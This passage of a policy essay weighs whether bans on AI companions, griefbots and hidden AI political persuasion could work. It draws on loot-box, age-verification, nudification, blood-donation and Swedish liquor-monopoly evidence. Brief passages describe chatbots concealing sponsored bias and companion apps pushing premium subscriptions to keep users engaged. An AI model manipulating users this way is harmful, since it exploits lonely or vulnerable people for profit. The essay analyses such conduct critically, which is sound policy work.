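| Will anyone involved complain? | Seldom: user and firm both want the deal | Sometimes: a relative may object | Yes, if voters discover who is addressing them |
| Are the sellers visible? | Yes for popular apps, no for software a user runs at home | Yes for firms, which have to advertise, but not for home-made bots | Often not, though a campaign's accounts may record the payment |
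| What would buyers use instead? | A general assistant, with many of the same risks | A general assistant, or recordings made before the death | The campaign's own staff and software, or human canvassers |
| Would the public support enforcement? | Many people dislike AI romance, but may not want to punish users | Many people dislike the idea, but would probably sympathise with the bereaved | Probably, since each party would want its rivals to obey |
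| Can foreigners supply it? | Easily | Easily, once a relative uploads the messages | Yes, but the campaign itself stays within the law's reach |
| Is the market small and new? | No: leading apps have tens of millions of users | Yes | Probably, though reliable figures are scarce |

A ban on selling AI companions does badly on most of these questions. Like Prohibition, it could quickly close the largest businesses and reduce total use, while the most attached users went elsewhere. Switching to a foreign app is much easier than travelling abroad for a surrogate, so the ban would stop fewer people than a surrogacy ban does, but it would also favour the rich less.

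Legal substitutes are a particular problem for a ban when they share whatever made the banned product harmful. Under Prohibition, wine-grape growers legally sold grape concentrate, which customers fermented at home. Similarly, if AI companions were banned, people could turn to general assistants, which many already use for company.

A ban on hidden advertising inside AI companions or on the sale of users' chat logs has better prospects. Users would have reason to report a breach, so in this respect such a ban is closer to the law against hired killing than to the one against heroin. But users can't report what they don't notice, and few people in Salvi's experiment with sponsored books detected the bias when the chatbot concealed it. Inspectors would need access to the firm's instructions and contracts.

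The market for griefbots is still small, which favours a ban. Gu, Roth and Wu's model suggests that a legislature that wanted to stop firms from selling griefbots should act before many people depend on them. But Caulkins wants governments to assess the likely illegal market before they impose a ban, and he concedes that this would slow them down when a new market is growing fast. A temporary ban on taking new customers could allow time for the assessment without cutting off existing users. Even a successful ban on sales would not stop people from making their own griefbots with a general assistant.

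A ban on persuasion services may work best if it targets the buyer. The Nordic model punishes people who buy sex, who are numerous and hard to find. A political campaign has a registered name, accounts and a candidate who would lose votes in a scandal, so it has much more to fear from an investigation. A law could forbid campaigns to pay for hidden persuasion, wherever the supplier was based. Rival campaigns would have a strong motive to report breaches, and former employees could supply evidence. The law would do little about a foreign government that bought the persuasion directly, because the authorities could reach neither the buyer nor the seller.

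## Can a ban on selling a digital service be enforced?

A government that bans the sale of AI companions may be unable to enforce the ban against a seller based abroad. But most sellers depend on other companies to rent them computers, process card payments and bring them customers through app stores and search engines. Many of these companies have offices and money in the country with the ban.

### Where a government can stop a sale

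| Where the law acts | What it can stop | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The service, any single feature, or a way of charging | Foreign or anonymous firms, and copies by other developers |
| Hosting company | The website or app's connection to its users | Sellers who move to a host in another country |
| App store | Installation on most phones, and payment through the store | Websites, and apps that pose as something else |
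| Payment processor | Card payments and subscriptions | Free services, other ways of paying, and sellers who disguise what they sell |
| Search and advertising companies | New customers finding the service | Existing users and word of mouth |
| User | Use itself, if officials can detect it | Most private use |

Developers are the best target for enforcement because they can change one feature without affecting the rest. A hosting company can cut off a companion app but can't remove the pictures that users pay to unlock. A revenue-model ban therefore needs the developer's cooperation, and if the developer refuses, the government may have to threaten to cut off the whole service. App stores have some of the same power as developers, since they review apps before listing them and can demand changes.

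Users are the worst target for enforcement. Officials would have to monitor private conversations to catch them, and many of those they punished would be people the law was meant to help.

### Loot boxes in Belgium

Belgium's rule against selling loot boxes (random prizes in video games) is the closest precedent for a revenue-model ban on AI companions. In 2018, the country's gambling regulator decided that existing law covered loot boxes. Xiao writes in *Breaking Ban* that the regulator then threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*, and Activision Blizzard kept one of its games out of the country.

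*The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 still sold loot boxes for real money. Peer Community in Registered Reports notes that Xiao could also reach some British loot boxes from Belgium, so removing them only from a game's Belgian version didn't necessarily prevent Belgians from reaching them. The audit didn't measure spending, so the ban may still have reduced how much Belgians spent on loot boxes.

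Evidence was easy to find, since a single researcher had checked all 100 games, but the regulator lacked the money and practical means to act on it. It might have done better to concentrate on Apple, whose store carried every game in the audit and which normally takes a commission on in-app purchases. A Belgian court referred a case against Apple to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, but *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that the parties settled before the EU court ruled.

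A ban on AI companion messages that users must pay to unlock would be about as easy to check, because an inspector could download the app and tell the companion something personal. Belgium's experience suggests that legislators should fund inspectors when they pass the ban.

### Pornography and age checks

Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required pornographic websites to verify that users are adults. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking everyone in almost all of those states, which was close to a ban on the service for adults there. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

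Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured the result with browsing records from about 550,000 Americans, including visits through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 sites before the blocks, about 50 were on sites that never complied, and this use continued. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to noncompliant sites, and 10 stopped.

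Age-verification laws appear to have a much larger effect if you look only at the company that complied. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* found that searches for the main compliant site fell by 51% in three months, while searches for a noncompliant rival rose by 48.1%.

Better compliance by websites would have helped only to a limited extent. Of the viewing time on sites that restricted access, 59% continued through VPNs, 21% moved to other sites and 21% stopped. If every site had complied and the VPN users had behaved as before, between 21% and 41% of the time would have stopped, depending on how many of the people who switched sites would have given up instead of getting a VPN.

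The study covered only adults, mostly on desktop computers, and missed private browsing. It also ended in 2024, before the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX, so fewer site operators may now feel safe ignoring the rules.

These shares give another rough check on the invented companion app with 1,000 subscribers. Suppose 59 of its 100 heavy users kept using it through a VPN and still lost $200 a month each, while 21 moved to a worse supplier and lost $300 each. Together they would lose $18,100 a month. If 59% of the 900 ordinary users also kept their $15 benefit and the rest got nothing, the net loss would be about $10,100 a month, compared with $6,500 if the government did nothing. This calculation treats shares of viewing time as shares of people. Companions are also harder to replace than videos, so fewer users might switch to a rival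 and more might use a VPN to return to the persona they knew.

Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub obeyed because it was famous and had already been through a scandal. Nintendo and EA probably also had more to lose in Belgium than obscure publishers did. A ban on AI companions might therefore remove the best-known apps first and leave their users with companies that worry less about the law.

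### Children in Australia and China

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their parents. *Early days, early insights* reports the first results, comparing children aged 10 to 15 before the rule and three months after it. The share with an account fell from 52% to 42%, but the share using at least one of the platforms fell only from 86% to 81%, since children can often watch without an account or use somebody else's.

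The regulator had earlier reported a bigger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). But an independent survey of 408 adolescents in New South Wales also found that most under-16s were still using the platforms. More than 85% were doing so after three months, mostly through their own accounts, according to Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*.

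About half of the children who kept an account told eSafety that the platform hadn't checked their age. Few had used a VPN, another person's identity document or a parent's help. As in Belgium and the American states, companies' failure to comply mattered more than users' evasion. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, June 2026) describes a bill that would raise the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (AdNews, 2026) adds that the regulator could demand documents from app stores and age-check companies, which would help it test the platforms' claims.

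Children also had little reason to leave on their own. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the rule after four months, and only about 5% two months later. The teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers did. This problem should be smaller for AI companions, because giving up a chatbot doesn't cut a teenager off from her friends the way leaving Snapchat does.

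Among parents whose children used social media, the share who didn't know about it rose from about a quarter before the rule to a third three months later. Children may have become more secretive, or parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem, and eSafety can't yet tell which. This side effect could matter more for AI companions, because a parent who stops asking about a private chatbot has few other ways to learn of it.

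China went further in 2019, limiting minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days, and in 2021 it cut this to an hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies must check players' real identities. Zendle, Flick and colleagues found in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023) that accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week after the 2019 rules. They had decided in advance that only a doubling would count as meaningful, so they treated this as no real change. Their data covered 7.04 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion accounts, as Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

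But the accounts were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't separate children from adults, and adults' play could have hidden a drop in children's play. In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied adolescents directly and found that most obeyed the 2021 rule and played less. Both results could be right. Strict age assurance may work when every player has to prove who they are to a company that needs the state's permission to operate. Doing the same for AI companions would link users' legal names to very private conversations.

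### Apps that make fake nude images

"Nudification" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. They are the clearest case of an AI service that governments have banned outright. The first few pictures are free, and signing up takes only an email address (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

Before the bans, large technology companies helped the trade run. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. Five of them used services from Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic and block attacks, and six let people log in with a Google account. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that Meta carried more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools that year, even though it blocked searches for words such as "nudify" and was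 suing one provider.

Reports differ on whether app stores kept nudification tools out. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) examined ten nudification websites and found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores that were specifically for making nudes. Indicator reported that these tools often had apps there. Some apps may be presented as ordinary photo editors, which could explain the difference. Offlimits also found that a Google search led straight to directories of nudification sites, so people didn't need the stores to find them.

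The trade became a political priority at the start of 2026, after users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Christian Institute's *UK Govt to criminalise ‘disgusting’ AI-generated nudes* recounts that Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began an investigation, and that X then blocked the practice in countries where it was illegal. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* reports that European authorities opened investigations under the EU's platform law and its data protection law.

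The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not mention nudification. By March 2026, the European Parliament and the Council had each added a ban on it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Britain and California also acted against nudification.

| Place | What the law forbids | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a nudification tool | Individuals and companies |
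| EU | Supplying or using AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Providers whose system is meant for this, or makes it foreseeable and lacks adequate safeguards; organisations that use a system for this purpose |
| California | Knowingly helping a deepfake pornography service to operate | Hosts and other suppliers, especially if they continue for 30 days after receiving evidence |

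All three laws apply to free services as well as paid ones. The EU's wording also covers a general image generator like Grok if its owner leaves out reasonable protections. EU fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Britain's ban became law on 29 April 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the Act would take effect, though The Next Web said a British ban was planned for the end of the year.

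Other rules deal with the images themselves. Platforms in Britain and the United States must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. San Francisco's city attorney has also acted against sites that make such images, suing the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024. By the following summer, ten of them were offline or closed to Californians.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten leading sites were still online that afternoon. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. Since about five sixths of the visits came from elsewhere, the sites could survive a complete EU block. Traffic seems to have grown since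 the previous October, though the two counts may cover different sites.

The first-day count shows that few operators closed in advance for fear of a fine, but it can't show that the ban has failed. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the tools from spreading, which may achieve more than writing to the operators. The law permits images that the person shown has agreed to, so a site can stay open and say that it checks for consent. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) warns that nobody can verify the sites' safeguards.

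### Why a victim makes the ban easier

Nudification has a victim who did not consent. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself has a strong reason to report it, whereas the user of an AI companion seldom has a reason to report the service.

A ban is also easier to define and defend when the service has a victim. If an inspector uploads a photograph of a volunteer who has refused permission and the service returns a nude image, that proves a breach. No similar test distinguishes an AI companion from a general assistant that responds warmly. Hardly anyone will argue publicly for a right to undress strangers, but many adults would defend their AI companions, and American courts might agree that those conversations are protected speech.

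A service can have victims without anyone finding out. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Sites had put links to nudification tools on pages about 22 members. Shultz and colleagues criticise European rules for relying on victims to find and report such material themselves. If somebody makes a picture and never shares it, the victim may never know.

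Some AI companions do have an identifiable victim, such as a sexual chatbot that imitates a real teacher. She could complain, and an inspector could compare the chatbot with her, so a ban on that product could rely on most of the same methods. The same is true of a griefbot that imitates someone who refused this in writing, if a relative is willing to report it.

### Models that anyone can download

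Developers have released many capable AI models for anyone to download. Hugging Face, which distributes such models, also hosts small web apps, called Spaces, that run on them. The company forbids non-consensual sexual images, but The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics found "virtually no safeguards" against tools that make them, and that only 3% of the Spaces it audited moderated their own output.

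Hugging Face can remove a Space, but no company can withdraw a model that someone has copied onto their own computer. That person doesn't need a host, an app store or a bank card to run the model, so a ban on sales can't stop them from using it.

A ban can still remove the marketing, the payments and much of the convenience. Advertisements reach people who weren't looking for a nudification tool, such as a 14-year-old boy scrolling through Instagram. Payments fund those advertisements and the computers that run the site. Convenience may matter most. Ten websites received 38 million visits in a month when free models could already do the same job, which suggests that most of the visitors preferred a site that did everything for them. Closing such sites would probably mean fewer victims, though it wouldn't protect a woman from a determined man with some technical skill.

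Companions are just as easy to copy. The warm chatbot in Kirk's experiment was a modified open model, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could give a similar model a name and a personality. If the law banned companions altogether, inspectors could not stop people from making their own this way.

The gap matters much less for a revenue-model ban. A person who runs an AI companion at home has no company charging to unlock pictures or selling chat logs, so they avoid the harm the ban addresses. Fake nudes, by contrast, harm the person in the picture wherever the software runs.

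### When companies write the rules

Apple, Google, Visa and Mastercard can exclude a seller from most of the world's customers without waiting for a legislature. In December 2020, a *New York Times* column accused Pornhub of hosting videos of child abuse. Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on the site within a week, and a few days later Pornhub removed every video from an unverified uploader.

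The removal included lawful material because videos were chosen by who had uploaded them, not by what they showed. It also led some of Pornhub's users to switch to competing sites, according to a study by Madio and others cited by Brown and colleagues.

Payment companies have since affected other kinds of content. In July 2025 the games store itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, after a campaign over a game about sexual violence led payment companies to question what it sold. The measure was crude, and developers whose games were entirely legal lost customers overnight. Earlier that year, pressure from payment companies had contributed to a more sensible rule at Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which banned models of real people and so protected them from fake nudes. Payment companies influenced both decisions without any public vote.

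A card network may find it cheaper to refuse all sexual companion apps than to check which ones keep children out, because it earns only a small fee from each subscription and a scandal could cost it far more. Adults who lost a companion this way could grieve as Replika's users did, even though no legislature had decided that the product was harmful. They would also have no obvious way to challenge the decision in court, since the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies such as Visa.

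Officials may be tempted to use this power for things they couldn't get through a legislature. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But a quiet request is harder to challenge than a written threat, and a company that depends on regulators may comply without being threatened.

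Companies can also be too lenient when a seller makes them money, as Meta was with its 25,000 advertisements. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the law to require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. But a host that fears liability may drop any site that attracts a complaint. California's 30-day rule reduces this risk by requiring evidence, though the host still has to judge the evidence.

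When a service's legality is disputed, as it is for most companion apps, a regulator or court should decide whether it is legal. It could name the seller and the breach, order app stores and payment companies to stop serving the seller by a certain date, and publish the order so that the seller could appeal. This would be slower than a decision by Visa. For images of child abuse, the order should take effect at once, before any appeal. A companion app that locks its voice messages could have a few weeks to remove the lock, and its users would keep the companion.

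## Would these services do less harm if nobody profited from them?

A regulator can order a companion app to unlock its voice messages, but the owner will still earn more when users stay longer and may soon find another way to keep them using the app. Rose Guingrich, a researcher who has randomly assigned people to talk to Replika, told Science Friday that the chatbots in most for-profit apps sometimes promote the premium subscription. A more thorough reform would keep the companion running without an owner who profits from extra use.

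### Who would run the service instead?

| Form | Who pays | Does the supplier gain from more use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Taxpayers | No, unless officials judge it by how much people use it | The state holds intimate conversations |
| Charity or hospice | Donors | Seldom, though large user numbers may impress donors | Little money for safety work |
| Prescription | A health service or insurer | Not if the fee covers a fixed course | It reaches only people whom a doctor agrees to treat |
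| Open model on the user's own computer | The user, in equipment and effort | No | Nobody notices if the user is in danger |
| Flat fee with a duty of loyalty | The user | Only if use leads to renewals | There is still an owner |

A duty of loyalty would oblige a firm to put its users' interests before its own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed such a duty for companies that hold personal data. Two other law professors, Lina Khan and David Pozen, doubted a similar proposal because a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may want the opposite of what users need.

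Some of these forms already exist for related services. The US government launched a chatbot at America.gov in September 2026. *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the administration wants the site to be the main portal for federal services, which makes it a public assistant rather than a companion. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open language model called Apertus in 2025, so a hospice could build a griefbot on a model that no company controls. Germany has let doctors prescribe approved health apps since 2020. When the scheme began, insurers paid a fixed price for each course, usually 90 days, however often the patient opened the app.

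Some US states also subsidise companion robots through public health-care programmes, according to *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026). In 2022, New York's Office for the Aging announced that it would give ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, to more than 800 older people. It later announced a "95% reduction in loneliness", but this figure came from users' own reports, without a comparison group. These users don't pay for ElliQ, but a private company still makes and owns it. If the state pays a fixed amount per robot, the company earns nothing extra from longer conversations.

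### Titmuss on blood

The belief that some things go better without payment owes much to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared paid blood donors in the United States with unpaid ones in Britain. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) summarises his main claims. He argued that paid blood would be less safe, because people who needed the money would hide their illnesses, and that it would cost more, because of waste and administration. He also argued that payment would leave people less free to give out of concern for strangers.

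Titmuss is now best known for the idea that paying donors drives out so much giving that the supply of blood falls. Niza and colleagues say he never predicted a fall, but Mellström and Johannesson attributed the idea to him and tested it in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*. They invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination that new donors need. Without payment, 43% agreed, compared with 33% of those offered 50 kronor (about $7) and 44% of those who could pass the money to a children's cancer charity. These differences could be due to chance. Among women, however, payment cut the share from 52% to 30%, a statistically significant drop, and the charity option restored it to 53%. Mellström and Johannesson hadn't designed the experiment to compare men and women, and Niza and colleagues note that larger studies didn't find the same difference.

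Experiments at real blood drives have mostly found that rewards increase donations. In *Rewarding Altruism*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim studied nearly 100,000 people and found that those offered a reward were more likely to give, especially if the reward was large. Some of these donors had switched from another drive or changed when they gave, so the total blood supply grew by less than the increase at the drives with rewards. In *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, a study in Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues (2012) found that only the more valuable rewards increased donations, and that the blood was just as safe. A wider review by Lacetera's team found that every reward except a free cholesterol test raised donations, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*.

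Niza and colleagues pooled five randomised studies of rewards worth only $3 to $15 and found no significant effect on the odds of donating. The result was compatible with anything from a 9% fall to a 63% rise, so it doesn't rule out a useful effect. Taken together, the studies suggest that a modest reward often brings in more blood and seldom drives donors away.

Titmuss had a better case on safety in 1970, when laboratories couldn't test for hepatitis C and depended more on donors' honesty. Older comparisons found more infections in paid donors' blood. The recent experiments can't fully settle whether that would still happen, because many offered small gifts to people who already gave, while Titmuss feared what larger payments would do to desperate people who had never given before.

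### The plasma that medicine depends on

Unpaid donors supply more than 85% of the world's blood donations, according to AABB's *Voluntary Donations Now Account for More Than 85% of Global Blood Collections* (2026). The World Health Organization wants countries to rely on unpaid donors, but commercial centres that pay donors supply at least 80% of "source plasma", the liquid part of blood collected specifically to make medicines (Weinstein, in *Regulation of plasma for fractionation in the United States*).

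Most of the world's plasma for medicines comes from Americans. Peter Jaworski, who favours payment, estimates in *America's Plasma Contribution to the World* that the United States collected 62.5 million litres in 2025, about 68% of the world total. *Global plasma collection* (Hotchko, 2025), an independent source, puts the world total for 2024 at about 90 million litres. Jaworski's American figure for that year would be 64% of that.

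Sellers receive about $65 a visit and may go twice a week, so they can earn up to about $6,800 a year. Centres often cluster in poorer neighbourhoods (KEDT, 2025), the kind of vulnerability that worries Satz. But countries that refuse to pay donors still need medicines made from plasma. France collected less than a third of the plasma it needed in 2024, and American plasma made up most of the shortfall. France's state-owned plasma company runs six collection centres in the United States. So a publicly owned supplier may still pay its donors, and an unpaid system at home may depend on a paid one abroad.

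### Kidneys without a price

Kidney exchange, in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors, works without payment. A volunteer who donates a kidney without choosing a recipient can start a longer chain, in which each patient's relative gives to the next patient. Roth told Thought Economics that some chains have produced tens of transplants. A donor in a chain may give a kidney after their own relative has received one, and so could back out, but Roth says donors very rarely do.

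The official *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) puts exchanges at 23.4% of the 6,419 American kidney transplants from living donors in 2024, or about 1,500. Thought Economics gives a higher share, about 30%. Even 1,500 is small compared with the roughly 94,000 people waiting for a kidney at any time (Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026)). Roth describes his work as "victory after victory in a war that we're losing." The ban on payment has not made access equal either. Black patients make up 30.5% of adults on the waiting list but only 13.0% of those who receive a kidney from a living donor.

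Kidney exchange is therefore a way to share out scarce things when people won't accept putting a price on them. Companions aren't scarce, because a firm can copy the software for as many users as its computers can serve. But the history of kidney exchange is useful to anyone drafting a sale ban. American law forbade giving "valuable consideration" for an organ, and for years it was unclear whether a swap counted. Congress settled the question in 2007 by permitting exchanges. A law against selling companions would also have to settle whether it covers free services that users get in exchange for their conversations.

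### Surrogacy without a profitable broker

Britain's surrogacy law is closer to the proposal for AI because it removes the profit-making intermediary. Since 1985 it has been a crime to run a surrogacy agency for profit, and non-profit organisations introduce surrogates to parents instead.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that paying a surrogate directly is illegal and that she may recover only "reasonable expenses". But SurrogacyUK (2026), a charity that supports surrogates and campaigns for reform, says payment isn't illegal, although a family court must consider it before making the couple the child's legal parents. The limit is weak in practice because courts put the child's welfare first. The Nuffield Council says they have never refused to recognise parents for paying too much.

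British surrogacy has survived without commercial agencies, but it is small. Courts recognise about 500 sets of parents a year, and in 2024–25 more applications involved surrogacy abroad than in Britain (Wired-Gov's *Surrogacy in the UK* (2026)). Parents who went abroad mentioned the shortage of surrogates in Britain, and the easier arrangements and greater legal certainty elsewhere. A charity offering an AI companion wouldn't face the same kind of shortage, but it would lose users to commercial apps if the companion was dull or hard to join.

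### Sweden's state liquor shops

Sweden's main alcohol retailer is an example of a seller that doesn't want to sell more. Only Systembolaget, a state company, may sell drinks stronger than 3.5% alcohol for people to take home. It has no profit motive, answers to the health ministry and has a mandate to reduce the harm from alcohol. Its shops charge the same prices everywhere and close on Sundays.

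Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly*, modelled what would happen if private sellers took over alcohol sales. They estimated how the number of shops, opening hours, prices and promotion would change, took the effect of each change from earlier research, and added the effects together.

| | Private liquor shops | Grocery shops |
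|---|---|---|
| Number of outlets | Three times as many | Sixteen times as many |
| Alcohol consumption per person | 20% higher | 31% higher |
| Extra deaths a year | 763 | 1,234 |

The model depends on assumptions, some of which came from expert opinion and from Canadian shops. Real privatisations have also tended to increase drinking, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 17 studies and found a median rise of 44.4% in sales of the drinks that moved to private shops. The middle half of the results ran from 4.5% to 122.5%. Sales of other drinks fell by a median of only 2.2%, so people mostly weren't swapping one drink for another. When Sweden took medium-strength beer back out of grocery shops in 1977, hospitals treated fewer people for alcohol disorders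 (Sherk, 2023, *The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems*).

Finland provides a counterexample. In 2018 it raised the alcohol limit for drinks sold in grocery shops from 4.7% to 5.5%. Kosonen, Jysmä and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Effects of the 2018 Alcohol Act Reform* that sales of the newly permitted drinks jumped, but people drank less of other alcohol and total consumption didn't appear to rise. Finland's public health institute had concluded in 2022 that the reform damaged health, according to Movendi International's *When liberalization is visible in injury statistics*. Movendi campaigns against alcohol, so it had reason to publicise that result. The reform left wine and spirits with the state monopoly, so it is weak evidence about abolishing a monopoly altogether.

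### Why liquor is a better guide than blood

Titmuss worried about how payment affects blood donors. A donor who needs money may lie about an illness, and one who would have given freely may feel that payment spoils the gift. AI companions have no donors, and the closest equivalent is the volunteers who write characters or moderate conversations. These volunteers might well do more for a charity than for a company, but their motives don't explain why a lonely man keeps talking to a companion until two in the morning.

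The worry with AI companions is that the seller gains when customers use them more. Sweden removed this incentive from liquor sales, though Systembolaget still charges its customers. If the estimates are right, its success supports letting people pay a supplier that has no reason to encourage heavier use, rather than banning sales.

A law could instead ban private owners from using notifications, locked pictures and pleas to stay when a user says goodbye. But a companion's behaviour depends on thousands of small choices about tone, memory and timing, and an owner who profits from use can look for ways to increase it that the law doesn't cover. A supplier that doesn't profit from use has less reason to do so. This is the best reason to change who owns a companion as well as how it behaves.

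The comparison with alcohol is limited. A drinker's risk generally rises with consumption, but researchers haven't established that a second hour with an AI companion does more harm than the first. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier users did worse, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so the extra use may not have caused the worse outcomes.

Systembolaget also limits drinking partly by being inconvenient. A Swede who runs out of wine on a Sunday has to wait, whereas an AI companion is available on the user's phone at any hour. A public supplier could turn off its companion at midnight, but that is when some users most need company.

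The most serious limit of this comparison is that Systembolaget has almost no competition. A charity that offered a gentler companion would have to compete with the commercial ones, and the Swedish estimates don't show how much good a non-profit seller does in that position. To copy the monopoly, a government would have to ban private companions. Online purchases from foreign sellers made up less than 1% of Swedish alcohol sales, but users could reach foreign companions far more easily because nothing has to be shipped.

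### Would a free companion be safer?

**Free services can foster dependence too.** Participants in Kirk's experiment grew attached to a warm chatbot that had nothing to sell, so removing the profit motive wouldn't prevent attachment. It would let the supplier make the chatbot less warm without losing income, but whether the supplier did so would depend on its instructions. American state lotteries are publicly owned and still advertise heavily, because their job is to raise money. A health department that had to prove its companion chatbot was popular might likewise reward staff for longer conversations. Officials would do better to judge the chatbot by whether users felt less lonely and saw more of other people after six months.

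**A state companion would hold intimate data.** A man might tell a companion that he had worked while claiming benefits, or that he was thinking of leaving the army. He would be unwise to trust it if it shared a login with the government's main portal. A government could also use it to influence his politics. Sweatman describes a study by Clara Xie, a doctoral student who is asking older people what should happen to a robot companion's secrets after its owner dies. That question would remain under public funding. The money could go to an independent body with a legal duty to keep conversations from other agencies, or to software that stored them only on the user's device. Storing them on the device protects privacy best, but then nobody else can tell when a user is planning suicide.

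**Charities can't afford to run these services safely.** Character.AI's income and losses imply that it was spending roughly $14 million a month on 12 million monthly users, or a little over a dollar per user. At that rate, a charity could serve 100,000 people for about $1.4 million a year, though a small supplier would probably pay more per user. The charity would also have to pay people to review conversations. If its software flagged 100 a day and each took 15 minutes to review, it would need about five full-time staff.

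Small commercial firms have the same difficulty. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that they read the flagged messages themselves. He added that anyone interested only in money would "drop all guardrails." Profitable firms don't always pay for safety, but well-meaning operators still need money for it. Several charities could share one review team, or a government could require one as a condition of its grant.

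**Removing the price may raise use.** The Swedish model assumes that a 10% rise in the price of beer cuts sales by about 8%, and people may respond similarly to the price of an AI companion. If a charity's design halved the loss to each heavy user from $200 a month to $100, but its free service attracted 200 heavy users where a paid one had 100, the total loss would still be $20,000 a month. A small flat fee would discourage some casual use without rewarding the charity for long sessions, and the charity could waive it for people who couldn't pay.

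A charity may be better suited to running a griefbot than a companion chatbot. Hospice staff often know the dying person and the family, so they could ask the patient for consent and find out whether a son or daughter objected. A hospice would have no reason to sell advertisements in the dead person's voice or keep relatives subscribing, and it could agree with them in advance how the conversations would end.

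Removing the profit motive would reduce harm least in political persuasion. Campaigns want votes rather than profit, and a deceptive chatbot would mislead voters just as badly if volunteers ran it for free as if a company charged for it.
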